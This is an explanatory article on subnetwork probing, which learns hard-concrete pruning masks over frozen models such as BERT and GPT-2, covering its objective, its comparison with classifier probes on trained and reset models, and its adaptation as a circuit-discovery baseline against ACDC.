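# Subnetwork probing: locating what a frozen model encodes by learning pruning masks

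## What is subnetwork probing, and how does it learn a mask?

Subnetwork probing (SP) is a method for testing whether a trained neural network encodes some property of its input, such as the grammatical category of each word in a sentence. It learns which of the network's weights to remove, without changing the others, so that the remaining network performs a task that depends on the property. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, NAACL 2021) proposed SP as an alternative to the usual test, which trains a small classifier on the network's output, and tried it on the language model BERT. Other researchers later adapted it to search for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular behaviour.

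### Classifier probes

Part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, determiner and so on, provides a simple example of the usual test. BERT's makers trained it on ordinary text without these labels, largely by having it predict missing words. The version that Cao and colleagues used, with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, turns each word into a vector of 768 numbers that depends on the words around it. To test whether those vectors carry the part of speech, a researcher freezes BERT (leaves its weights unchanged), runs labelled sentences through it, and trains a small classifier to predict each word's tag from its vector. The classifier is a probe, a small trained tool for testing whether a model encodes a given property. If it tags new sentences accurately, the researcher takes that as evidence that BERT encodes part of speech.

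But the classifier can also learn the task itself. If the vectors only identified each word, the classifier could still score well by memorising that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is usually a noun. In practice, the MLP-1 probe, a classifier with one hidden layer that Cao and colleagues used for comparison, tagged about 90% of words correctly on BERT, and still about 87% after they had randomised everything in BERT above its table of word vectors. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether BERT encodes the property or the probe learned the task from the labels.

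Changing the size of the classifier replaces one problem with another. A linear classifier can't learn much by itself, but it misses whatever BERT stores in a non-linear form. A deeper one can find such patterns, but it is also complex enough to learn the task from scratch.

Cao and colleagues wanted a probe that removes parts of the model instead of adding a learner on top. If some part of BERT already computes what tagging needs, then deleting the rest should leave a smaller network, called the subnetwork, whose output a simple final layer can use to predict the tags.

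### Masks over fixed weights

Engineers had long pruned networks to make them smaller, by setting some of the weights to zero. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023), which describes a software toolkit that implements subnetwork probing, recommends this method as a baseline for more sophisticated ones. A mask records which weights to prune, with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete. Multiplying each weight by its mask value gives the pruned network. Because the mask is separate from the weights, it can be trained while the weights stay fixed.

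Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, did this with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. For each new task they kept the trained weights fixed and learned a mask and a new final layer. On a dataset of 196 kinds of car, the masked network had an error rate of 11.9%, compared with 12.5% for a copy with all its weights retrained for cars and 54.7% for the unmasked network with a new final layer. The mask switched off only 17% of the weights. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, got a similar result in language. Across eleven tasks, masks over BERT's fixed weights did about as well as fine-tuning, the standard practice of retraining all the weights. In part-of-speech tagging both reached 97.7%.

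Gradient descent can evidently find useful subnetworks in a frozen network. But choosing a mask is also a way of learning a task, which is a problem for a probing method. When Mallya and colleagues tried their method on a network with random weights, the mask and final layer together still classified 29% of flower photographs correctly among 102 classes, compared with about 1% for guessing and 95% when starting from ImageNet weights. Zhao and colleagues also found that different random starting points gave different masks for the same task, with similar performance.

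Subnetwork probing therefore has an ambiguity like that of the classifier probe, because the mask may find an ability the model already has or assemble a new one from the model's weights. Cao and colleagues aim to reveal what the model already captures, but their search closely resembles the ones above. Any claim that it does so has to rest on how tightly they restrict the mask and on how the method behaves on reset models, whose learned weights have been randomised.

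### Turning a switch into something trainable

A mask over d weights has 2^d possible settings, far too many to try. Gradient descent avoids this search, but it needs quantities that change smoothly, and each mask value is either 0 or 1. Mallya and colleagues, and later Zhao and colleagues, kept a real-valued score for each mask value. They rounded the score to 0 or 1 whenever they ran the network, then updated it as if they hadn't rounded it. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) had earlier objected, in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, that this kind of shortcut gives biased gradients. Their alternative, which Cao and colleagues adopted, draws each mask value at random from the hard concrete distribution during training. The values lie between 0 and 1 and are often exactly 0 or 1, but the distribution has a parameter that gradient descent can adjust.

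Each mask has one such parameter, θ. The higher θ is, the more likely the masked part is to stay in the network. Each training step computes a mask value Z from θ as follows.

1. Draw a random number U, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute S = σ( (log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β ). Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The constant β is the temperature, and a lower temperature pushes S closer to the two ends.
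3. Stretch S and clamp it: Z = min(1, max(0, S(ζ − γ) + γ)), with γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1.

The third step makes the distribution "hard". S can get close to 0 and 1 but never reaches them. Stretching widens its range to between −0.1 and 1.1, and clamping then sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1.

Cao and colleagues do not state a value for β in their paper, so this example uses β = 2/3, as Louizos and colleagues did. Captum, an interpretability library, has a ready-made version called *BinaryConcreteStochasticGates* with the same default β and the same γ and ζ. If the draw is U = 0.5, then log(U / (1 − U)) = log 1 = 0, and S = σ(1.5θ).

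| θ | S | After stretching | Mask Z | Probability that Z is not 0, over all draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.953 | 1.043 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| −2 | 0.047 | −0.043 | 0 | 0.40 |

The last column matters because U changes from step to step. With θ = −2, a draw of U = 0.7 gives a mask of about 0.08 instead of 0. A weight that looks switched off therefore still has a nonzero mask in about two steps out of five, so it can be restored during training if it proves useful.

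### The objective

The procedure multiplies each weight by its mask value, runs the masked model on a labelled example, and measures how wrong the prediction is, which is the task loss. The quantity to minimise is the average task loss over all possible draws of U. Cao and colleagues estimate this average from a single draw per step, which is noisy but takes little compute.

The task loss alone would leave any harmless weight in place. To get a small subnetwork, they add a penalty on masks that are likely to be on:

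R(θ) = (1/d) × Σ σ( θᵢ − β log(−γ/ζ) )

Each term in the sum is the probability that one of the d masks is not zero, so R is the expected fraction of masks still on. (Cao and colleagues write R as the expected L0 norm of θ, but the non-zero entries that this norm counts are those of the mask.) With the constants of the example, −β log(−γ/ζ) is about 1.6, so each term is σ(θ + 1.6). Substituting the three values of θ gives the last column of the table. The full objective is the average task loss plus λR(θ), where λ sets how much accuracy to trade for a smaller network.

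When a sample falls below 0 or above 1 and is clamped, a small change in θ doesn't alter Z, so the task loss gives that mask no gradient on that step. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their method. The penalty still provides a gradient, because it is a smooth function of θ and doesn't depend on the sample. For a mask with probability p of being non-zero, the penalty's slope is p(1 − p) multiplied by λ/d, which is positive for every θ. In the example, leaving out the factor λ/d, the slope is about 0.24 at θ = −2 and 0.03 at θ = 2.

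As long as λ is above zero, the penalty pushes every θ down on every step, whatever mask value was sampled. The task loss can push θ back up only on steps where the sampled value falls strictly between 0 and 1, which happens about 37% of the time at θ = 2 or θ = −2. A useful weight gets enough of these upward pushes to keep its θ high, but a weight that makes no difference to the task gets none, so its θ drifts down until its mask is nearly always 0.

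After training, the mask must become deterministic. Louizos and colleagues do this by dropping U and applying the stretch and clamp to σ(θ). The result can still be a fraction, such as 0.96 for θ = 2 or 0.04 for θ = −2. A fractional mask rescales a weight instead of keeping or deleting it, so a true subnetwork also requires rounding each mask to 0 or 1. Cao and colleagues don't state this step explicitly, but they count one bit per mask when measuring a probe's complexity, which assumes values of 0 or 1. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), a later study that used the method, describes the rounding as comparing each mask with a threshold.

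Lepori and colleagues also offer continuous sparsification, a deterministic technique in which a soft mask gradually hardens during training.

### Training the mask and the head together

A masked BERT still outputs vectors, so Cao and colleagues use a classification head to turn them into tags. For part-of-speech tagging, the head is a single linear layer that maps the 768 numbers in a vector to a score for each possible tag, followed by a softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities. The head starts out untrained, and gradient descent adjusts it at the same time as the masks.

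Subnetwork probing adds a trained linear layer to the end of BERT, which is easy to overlook because the method's appeal is that it only removes parts of the model. If the tags are the 17 universal categories of the Universal Dependencies scheme, which supplied the data, that layer has about 13,000 weights. The mask and the linear layer can also adapt to each other, because the mask can shape BERT's output into something this particular layer can classify well. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the linear layer as coming after the mask, but Cao and colleagues describe one search over both. The comparison with the MLP-1 probe is still reasonable because that probe has the same kind of linear layer on top of its hidden layer, and the two methods differ in what comes before it.

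Training lasts 30 epochs, or passes through the data, each covering 12,541 English sentences in the case of tagging. The optimiser is Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.2 for the masks and 0.00005 for the head. Both rates increase from zero at the start of training. The masks probably need the higher rate because a mask flips only when its θ moves by several units, and Adam's steps are roughly as large as the learning rate. At 0.2, θ can move from 2 to −2 in about 20 steps, compared with about 80,000 at 0.00005.

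Cao and colleagues introduced a schedule for the penalty weight λ to improve the search. λ stays at zero for the first quarter of training (seven and a half epochs), rises linearly over the next half, and then stays at its maximum, which is 1 in their main experiments. At first, only the task loss trains the masks and the head, so the penalty starts to encourage deletion only after the masked model and head can already perform the task.

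The initial mask value can also be a sensitive choice with the hard concrete distribution, according to *Subnetwork probing*, the documentation for a loose adaptation of the method in AutoCircuit, a library for finding circuits. The adaptation's default is the value that Cao and colleagues used.

### Weights, neurons and matrices

Nothing in the formulas requires one mask per weight. Louizos and colleagues had already let groups of weights share a single gate, and Cao and colleagues use the same trick to make their probe more or less flexible. They tried nine group sizes, counting 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights in BERT:

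- One mask per matrix gives 72 masks. The probe can only keep or delete whole matrices.
- One mask per neuron covers a column of 768 weights and gives 55,296 masks. This is the default in their experiments.
- One mask per weight gives about 42 million masks.

(The count is a simplification. BERT-base does have 72 weight matrices in its 12 layers, but 24 of them are four times that size, so masking all of them at the two finer levels would take more masks than this.)

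The choice between masking weights and masking neurons affects what a successful subnetwork means. Masking single weights can produce computations that the original model never performed. Mallya and colleagues give the example of a row of weights 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 and 1, which masking can turn into 0, 0.9, −0.5 and 0, or into 0, 0.9, −0.5 and 1, each of which responds to a different input pattern. With 42 million such choices, learning a mask can easily build a tagger that the original model didn't contain. A neuron mask has much less of this freedom because it removes a whole column of weights and leaves the others unchanged. It still has some, because removing a neuron changes what later layers receive.

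A mask that can only keep or remove whole matrices is imprecise. If one matrix serves both tagging and something unrelated, the mask has to keep both or remove both. At this setting, the mask is also no longer the main thing being trained, because it has only 72 switches while the tagging head has roughly 13,000 adjustable weights. The complexity measure of Cao and colleagues counts only the switches.

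## Does it reveal more than a trained classifier?

Cao and colleagues compared subnetwork probing with the MLP-1 probe on three tasks: part-of-speech tagging; dependency parsing, which finds the word that each word depends on and the relation between them (in "the dog barked", "dog" is the subject of "barked"); and named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations. On trained BERT, the subnetwork probe was more accurate on all three. This could mean only that masks are better at learning tasks, so the researchers added two tests from an existing debate about classifier probes. One applies the probe to a reset model, and the other measures how much information it takes to specify the probe.

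### Where the two tests came from

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained classifiers on LSTMs, an older kind of language network. When the classifiers had all the labelled sentences, an untrained LSTM with random weights came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on tagging. With 1% of the sentences, it scored below every trained model and below the simple method of giving each word its most common tag. They argue that this happens because a classifier with plenty of examples can memorise combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. In support, they found that a classifier could identify a word's neighbours more accurately from the untrained network than from any trained one.

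Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and changed the task instead. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. No language model could have learned these tags beforehand, so they used accuracy on the control task to measure what the probe can memorise. On the language model ELMo, an MLP-1 probe scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. They call this difference selectivity, and it was 4.5 points for MLP-1 and 26.0 for the linear probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe. Cao and colleagues discuss control tasks but report results only for reset models.

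The second test, of probe size, starts from a question in Voita and Titov's (2020) *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*: how many bits would it take to send someone the correct labels if they already had the model's vectors? The sender also has to transmit the probe, directly or indirectly, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer. On one layer of ELMo, a probe's accuracy was only modestly higher on real tags (97.5%) than on random ones (91.9%), but the message took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones.

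Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, plot probes' accuracy against their complexity. One probe is better than another if it is simpler and more accurate. They argue that neither quantity is enough alone. If only very simple probes count, a representation that only identifies each word does better than BERT on tagging, because the task depends mostly on word identity. They conclude that tagging is too easy to show what BERT adds, and recommend full dependency parsing instead. They also warn that a measure like Voita and Titov's depends on a prior choice about which probes count as simple.

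### Accuracy on trained and reset BERT

Cao and colleagues reset BERT in two ways. Resetting the encoder randomises BERT's layers but keeps its trained word vectors, and resetting everything randomises those too. The table gives their results for neuron masks and a full-rank MLP-1 probe, with fine-tuning for reference. The scores are accuracy for tagging and the labelled attachment score for parsing, which is the percentage of words given the right head and relation. For entities, the score is F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of guesses that are right. The last two columns show the trained score minus each reset score.

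| Task | Method | Trained | Encoder reset | All reset | Gap, encoder reset | Gap, all reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tagging | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 | 5.86 | 21.86 |
| Tagging | MLP-1 | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 | 3.72 | 21.09 |
| Tagging | Fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 | 9.22 | 11.27 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 | 32.55 | 47.02 |
| Parsing | MLP-1 | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 | 22.56 | 33.84 |
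| Parsing | Fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 | 10.83 | 15.45 |
| Entities | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 | 19.85 | 57.11 |
| Entities | MLP-1 | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 | 15.45 | 31.55 |
| Entities | Fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 | 11.88 | 23.60 |

The clearest result is in parsing, where the subnetwork probe scores 10 points higher than MLP-1 on trained BERT and about the same with the encoder reset. The abstract's claim that the subnetwork probe is less accurate on random models is only partly true. In tagging, it is more accurate than MLP-1 on both reset models. It is much less accurate only in entity recognition with everything reset, where it scores 30.83 against MLP-1's 53.25. Cao and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, with no spread across random seeds, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

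The subnetwork probe has a larger gap than MLP-1 in all six comparisons, though on tagging with everything reset the difference is under one point. But a larger gap doesn't necessarily make a method a better probe. Fine-tuning has the largest gap on tagging with the encoder reset, even though it changes every weight in BERT and is the opposite of a low-complexity probe.

### The size of the probe

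Cao and colleagues compare the complexity of the two probes in bits, counting one bit for each mask and between 1 and 32 bits for each parameter of MLP-1. One bit per parameter is an underestimate, since MLP-1's parameters are real numbers. Its hidden layer multiplies BERT's 768-number vector by UVᵀ, where U and V each have 768 rows and r columns. This gives 2 × 768 × r = 1,536r parameters, excluding the normalisation step, so a smaller r makes the probe simpler.

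| Probe | Parameters | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One mask per matrix | 72 | 72 |
| MLP-1, r = 1 | 1,536 | 1,536 to 49,152 |
| MLP-1, r = 768 | 1,179,648 | 1.2 million to 37.7 million |

Cao and colleagues found the subnetwork probe more accurate than MLP-1 at every number of bits they tested. The subnetwork probe is still accurate on tagging and parsing with only 72 bits, whereas MLP-1's accuracy drops sharply at around 20,000 bits.

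Counting BERT's larger matrices at full size doubles the paper's totals for the finer masks, to 110,592 masks of 768 weights each or 85 million masks of one weight each. The neuron probe is still less than a tenth of the size of the full-rank MLP-1, even if each MLP-1 parameter counts as only 1 bit. The weight probe is larger than MLP-1 even at 32 bits per MLP-1 parameter, with or without the correction.

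The count also omits the classification head for both probes, which is more serious. The tagging head has roughly 13,000 weights. Counting one bit for each raises the smallest subnetwork probe from 72 bits to about 13,000, and a 20,000-bit MLP-1 probe to about 33,000. The subnetwork probe is still smaller, but by a factor of about 2.5 instead of nearly 300.

Cao and colleagues also don't report how well the head alone does on unmasked BERT, which would count as 0 bits by their measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a later study of the language model GPT-2, included a linear classifier modelled on their head, which tagged 89.6% of words correctly, compared with 94.0% for a larger classifier. The head may therefore account for much of the 72-bit result.

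### Stronger penalties and the location of each task

The main results use a maximum penalty weight λ of 1, and Cao and colleagues also tried 5, 25 and 125. None of these values gives the pattern described in the abstract on all three tasks, with the subnetwork probe scoring above MLP-1 on trained BERT and below it on the reset models. At 25, tagging fits this pattern. The subnetwork probe scores 90.66 on trained BERT, slightly above MLP-1, and 86.23 and 68.65 on the two reset models, slightly below it. But its score for entities on trained BERT falls to 72.26, well below the 84.80 of MLP-1. At 125, the penalty removes too much, and the probe tags words better with the encoder reset (86.10) than on trained BERT (84.86).

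The paper concludes that the subnetwork probe is more selective than MLP-1 at every value of λ except 125. The gaps are consistent with this except for entities at λ = 25 with the encoder reset, where MLP-1 has the larger gap (15.45 points, against 14.44 for the subnetwork probe).

A mask also shows where in the model the surviving weights are, which a classifier on the output can't do. To locate each task, Cao and colleagues looked for the smallest subnetwork that still worked reasonably well. Of the four λ values, they took the largest that kept accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning, then counted the attention weights left in each layer. The tagging subnetwork was lowest in BERT, followed by parsing and then entities. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a classifier at each layer. When the encoder was reset, the remaining weights were spread evenly across the layers, which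 suggests that the order comes from BERT's training and not from the search.

Going by the published scores, the rule selects a penalty of λ = 25 for tagging and parsing but λ = 5 for entities, because the entity score falls too far at 25. The entity subnetwork was therefore under less pressure to shrink, which makes its position harder to compare with those of the other two.

### Could the mask be building the answer?

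MLP-1 has access only to the output of BERT's last layer, while a mask can change the computation in every layer. Suppose BERT computes a grammatical relation in its middle layers and later discards some of it. A mask can remove the weights that discard it, but MLP-1 can't recover the lost information. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that using the entire model is one source of their probe's strength. The 10-point advantage in parsing may therefore come from access to the middle layers rather than from pruning itself. A classifier with access to all the layers would be a fairer comparison.

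This access also gives the mask more opportunity to construct something new, even from random weights. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) left every weight in Wide ResNet-50, a large image network, at its random starting value. By learning only which weights to keep, they found a subnetwork that classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as ResNet-34, a smaller network with trained weights. They attribute this to the huge number of subnetworks available. If each has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the probability that none of S subnetworks is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S. This approaches zero as S grows, and S doubles with every extra weight.

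Masks can also find subnetworks that perform well in random language models. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) combined trained word vectors with random layers, much like BERT with its encoder reset. On German-to-English translation, masks over a random network of double width scored 34.14 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 34.66 for a fully trained network of standard width. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) has since proved that random transformers contain such subnetworks. *Break It Down* (2023), which used masks to look for separate subroutines in image and language models, gives this as a reason to repeat any mask training on random networks. If the results were the same, they would reveal little about what the original model had learned.

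Cao and colleagues can reply that their neuron masks scored only 54 on parsing with the encoder reset, compared with 87 on trained BERT. This may be because a neuron mask has fewer bits to set. It must keep or delete 768 weights together, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues chose among individual weights. But Cao and colleagues report no reset results for weight masks, and they measured accuracy against probe size only on trained BERT.

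The reset test also can't rule out that a mask builds a parser from features BERT learned for other purposes. Random weights give a probe much less to build with than trained ones, so a probe that fails on a reset model may still build much of the parser itself on a trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain scan that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish, recommends comparing every interpretability method's findings with those from a randomised network, but calls correcting such false positives "a low bar".

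### Probes without a trained head

*Probing via Prompting* removes the classification head, and its results show how a reset test can mislead. The method keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and trains a prefix, a sequence of vectors placed before the input, so that GPT-2 produces the label as its next token. On tagging, the prefix scored 94.3% with trained GPT-2 and 13.1% with a randomised one, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag. A classifier with hidden layers scored 94.0% with the trained model and 47.9% with the randomised one. By the reset test, the prefix is a much better probe because its score falls much further when GPT-2 is randomised.

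The control task gave the opposite result. The prefix learned random tags with 74.5% accuracy on trained GPT-2, higher than either classifier, but with only 7.7% on randomised GPT-2. *Probing via Prompting* treats this as a weakness of control tasks, since the score depends on the model as well as the probe. The figures are also a problem for the reset test, because the gap between the trained and randomised models is 67 points even though GPT-2 can't have encoded arbitrary tags that the researchers invented afterwards. A trained model makes word identity easy to use, and a probe can learn new tasks from it. How far this applies to masks is unknown, because Cao and colleagues did not report a control task.

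Like Cao and colleagues, the study then pruned the model to see where it stores each property, in this case removing whole attention heads from GPT-2 while training the prefix. This placed tagging highest in the network of the five tasks, above entities. Pruning with a linear classifier instead placed entities above tagging, as Cao and colleagues had found in BERT. Since the model and the labelled data were the same, the order depends at least partly on the probe.

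*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) changes the method more substantially. Circuit probing addresses concerns about both the trained head and the freedom to alter the whole model. It learns a neuron mask within a single attention or MLP block.

1. Choose a variable that the model might compute, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.
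2. Train the mask so that the block's outputs are close together when the variable has the same value and far apart when it differs.
3. Pick one output at random for each value, and classify new inputs by which of these they are nearest to.
4. Delete the neurons that the mask selected from the full model, and see whether its behaviour changes.

Researchers tested circuit probing on small models trained in arithmetic, where they could work out which variables each model needed. One model learned to compute the remainder when a² + b is divided by 113. It doesn't need b², but linear and non-linear classifiers both recovered b² with 100% accuracy, because b determines b². Circuit probing scored 54.9%, where chance was 50%. During training, the classifiers found a² almost from the start, while circuit probing found it emerging gradually, before the model's sudden improvement on new examples.

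In GPT-2 Small, deleting the neurons found in the sixth layer's attention block made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while deleting equal numbers of other neurons did not. Lepori and colleagues found no circuit for this kind of agreement in the larger GPT-2 Medium, but they caution that the method can't yet show that a real-world model lacks a computation. Deletion alone can also mislead, since removing the neurons selected for b² ruined the arithmetic model's performance even though those neurons didn't compute b².

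### A subnetwork that outperforms its model

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* used the original form of subnetwork probing to study what a successful subnetwork does. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or to convert sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects. The researchers tested the models on sentences where such phrases modified indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("the friend in the room broke a cup").

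| Task | New position of the phrase | Full model | Subnetwork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Logical formulas | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The study presents these results as evidence that part of the trained model already implements an algorithm for the new sentences. But the masks, unlike the full model, were trained on examples of those sentences. The study relies on Cao and colleagues for the assumption that a mask learns little by itself, and their evidence came from different tasks and a much larger, pretrained model. The subnetworks also kept roughly 50 to 70% of the weights in most layers, so they weren't especially small.

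The researchers then removed grammatical information from the subnetworks' internal vectors. Removing all information about how words group into phrases brought accuracy on the indirect-object sentences close to zero. If the subnetwork handled these sentences by grammatical rules, removing only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects should have had the same effect. Accuracy fell by much less, so the researchers concluded that the subnetwork relied partly on a shortcut that doesn't follow the grammar. In translation, performance after this removal levelled off after about 200 of the 500 training epochs, while the intact subnetwork kept improving.

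## How did it compare with ACDC at finding circuits?

The probing studies looked for masks that made a model produce labels researchers had chosen. Conmy and colleagues instead used masks to find which parts of a language model produce a behavior it already has. Their paper introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a competing search method, and adapted subnetwork probing (SP) as a baseline.

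### Circuits and ACDC

One test case was indirect object identification (IOI). Given a sentence like "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary gave the milk to", the language model GPT-2 Small usually continues with "John", the name that appears only once. Researchers led by Kevin Wang had traced this behavior by hand to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. A set of such components and the connections between them is a circuit, which is a subgraph of the model.

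The graph's nodes are attention heads and MLP layers (which process each word's vector separately). Each node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, so an edge runs from every node to every later one. Conmy and colleagues also split each head's input into three parts (the query, key and value), which gives GPT-2 Small 32,923 edges. Their version of the hand-found IOI circuit has 1,041 of them.

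Activation patching tests whether an edge matters. The researcher first runs the model on an altered prompt in which no name repeats, such as one about Alice, Bob and Charlie. They then run it on the original prompt, but replace what one component sends to another with its value from the altered run, called the corrupted activation. If the prediction barely changes, that edge wasn't carrying anything important about which name repeats.

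ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, applying this test one by one to the edges that enter each node.

1. Replace the edge's activation with the corrupted one.
2. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's next-word probabilities P and the reduced graph's probabilities Q. This is Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)) over all possible next words w, and it is zero when the two sets of predictions match.
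3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. On 50 IOI sentences, with τ = 0.0575 and heads left whole, ACDC took eight minutes and returned nine heads, all among the 26. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. ACDC reruns the model for each edge it tries, whereas SP trains all its masks at once.

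### Turning the probe into a circuit finder

Conmy and colleagues made three main changes to SP.

- **No classification head.** GPT-2 already predicts the next word, so it doesn't need one. Omitting the head changes the original search more than Conmy and colleagues suggest, because Cao and colleagues trained it together with the mask. It also removes the worry that the head has learned the task.
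- **KL divergence as the loss.** The mask now has to reproduce the full model's predictions, including its mistakes, instead of giving correct answers. A subnetwork that outperforms its model, like those in the study of compositional generalisation, would be penalised for the difference.
- **Blended activations.** In the original method, a component's output shrank towards zero as its mask fell. In the adapted version, a component with mask Z outputs Z × a(x) + (1 − Z) × a(x′), where a(x) is its activation on the original prompt and a(x′) its activation on the corrupted one. A mask of 0 therefore has the same effect as activation patching.

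They also kept the learning rate constant. Their version keeps only the frozen model, the hard concrete masks and the penalty on masks that are on from the original method. Each mask covers a component, so this version is node SP.

### Recovering circuits found by hand

Besides IOI, the main comparison used two tasks whose circuits other researchers had described. In Docstring, a four-layer model has to choose the right variable name when documenting a Python function. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 Small completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" and should choose a number above 43.

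Varying τ for ACDC, or the penalty weight λ for SP, produces a range of circuits from small to large. For each circuit, Conmy and colleagues calculated the share of the reference circuit's edges that it included (true positives) and the share of all other edges that it included (false positives). The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second, where 1 means perfect recovery and 0.5 is chance. They repeated the calculation for nodes. The task score in the table depends on the task, such as how much more strongly the model predicts the correct name than the wrong one in IOI.

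| Search objective | Removed parts replaced by | Task | ACDC, edges | SP, edges | ACDC, nodes | SP, nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | Corrupted activations | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.950 | 0.928 |
| KL divergence | Corrupted activations | Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.890 | 0.827 |
| KL divergence | Corrupted activations | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.880 | 0.842 |
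| Task score | Corrupted activations | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| Task score | Corrupted activations | Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.766 | 0.811 |
| Task score | Corrupted activations | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.777 | 0.797 |
| KL divergence | Zeros | Docstring | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.837 | 0.420 |
| KL divergence | Zeros | Greater-Than | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.887 | 0.134 |
| KL divergence | Zeros | IOI | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.458 | 0.605 |

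With KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC recovers the edges better than SP on each of the three tasks, by a little under 0.05. When the search optimises the task score instead, SP does much better on Greater-Than and IOI, and ACDC falls below chance on Greater-Than. SP's results are more consistent than ACDC's as long as the replacements are corrupted activations.

SP's edge scores are all below chance when zeros replace the removed activations, which is the setting closest to the original method. Conmy and colleagues generally advise against zeros because they disrupt the model more than corrupted activations do. They make an exception of sorts for two tiny models whose weights a program called Tracr compiled from code. Most activations in those models are zero anyway, and ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly.

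The reference circuits are unreliable. Conmy and colleagues warn that the people who found them probably included some unnecessary edges and missed important ones. On the Docstring task, the full model scores the correct variable name 0.48 above the wrong ones on average, but the reference circuit on its own scores it 1.6 below them. ACDC's highest AUC, 0.982, is for Docstring, so it measures agreement with a circuit that doesn't perform the task.

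### Scoring a node method by its edges

Node SP chooses which nodes to keep but doesn't choose among the edges between them. To score it on edges, Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two kept nodes as part of its circuit.

Suppose the true circuit is a chain of five nodes in successive layers, A → B → C → D → E. If SP picks exactly these nodes, the scoring rule credits it with the chain's four edges and also with A → C, A → D, A → E, B → D, B → E and C → E, so six of its ten edges are wrong. In general, n nodes in successive layers have n(n − 1)/2 possible edges, and a chain uses n − 1 of them, so the share of correct edges is only 2/n. ACDC can remove the extra edges individually.

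How much this lowers the AUC depends on the model and the circuit. GPT-2 Small has almost 32,000 edges outside the reference IOI circuit, so six wrong edges raise the false positive rate by only about 0.02 percentage points. Six errors would matter much more in a model with only a few dozen edges. The reference circuit is also dense, because Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next. A rule that includes all possible edges suits such a circuit better than it suits a chain.

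The node scores avoid the problem, so Conmy and colleagues included them as a fairer test of SP. With KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC still leads on all three tasks. Its lead shrinks from 0.045 to 0.022 on Docstring and from 0.046 to 0.038 on IOI, but grows from 0.047 to 0.063 on Greater-Than. The edge scoring therefore explains little of ACDC's lead in this comparison.

### Missing parts and false circuits

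Both methods tend to miss components that work against the correct answer. The IOI circuit contains "negative name mover" heads, which lower the score of the correct name. Removing them improves the task score, so a search that optimises only this score is likely to discard them. ACDC did not find them at any threshold when it optimised the task score, which probably explains part of its poor result on IOI in that setting.

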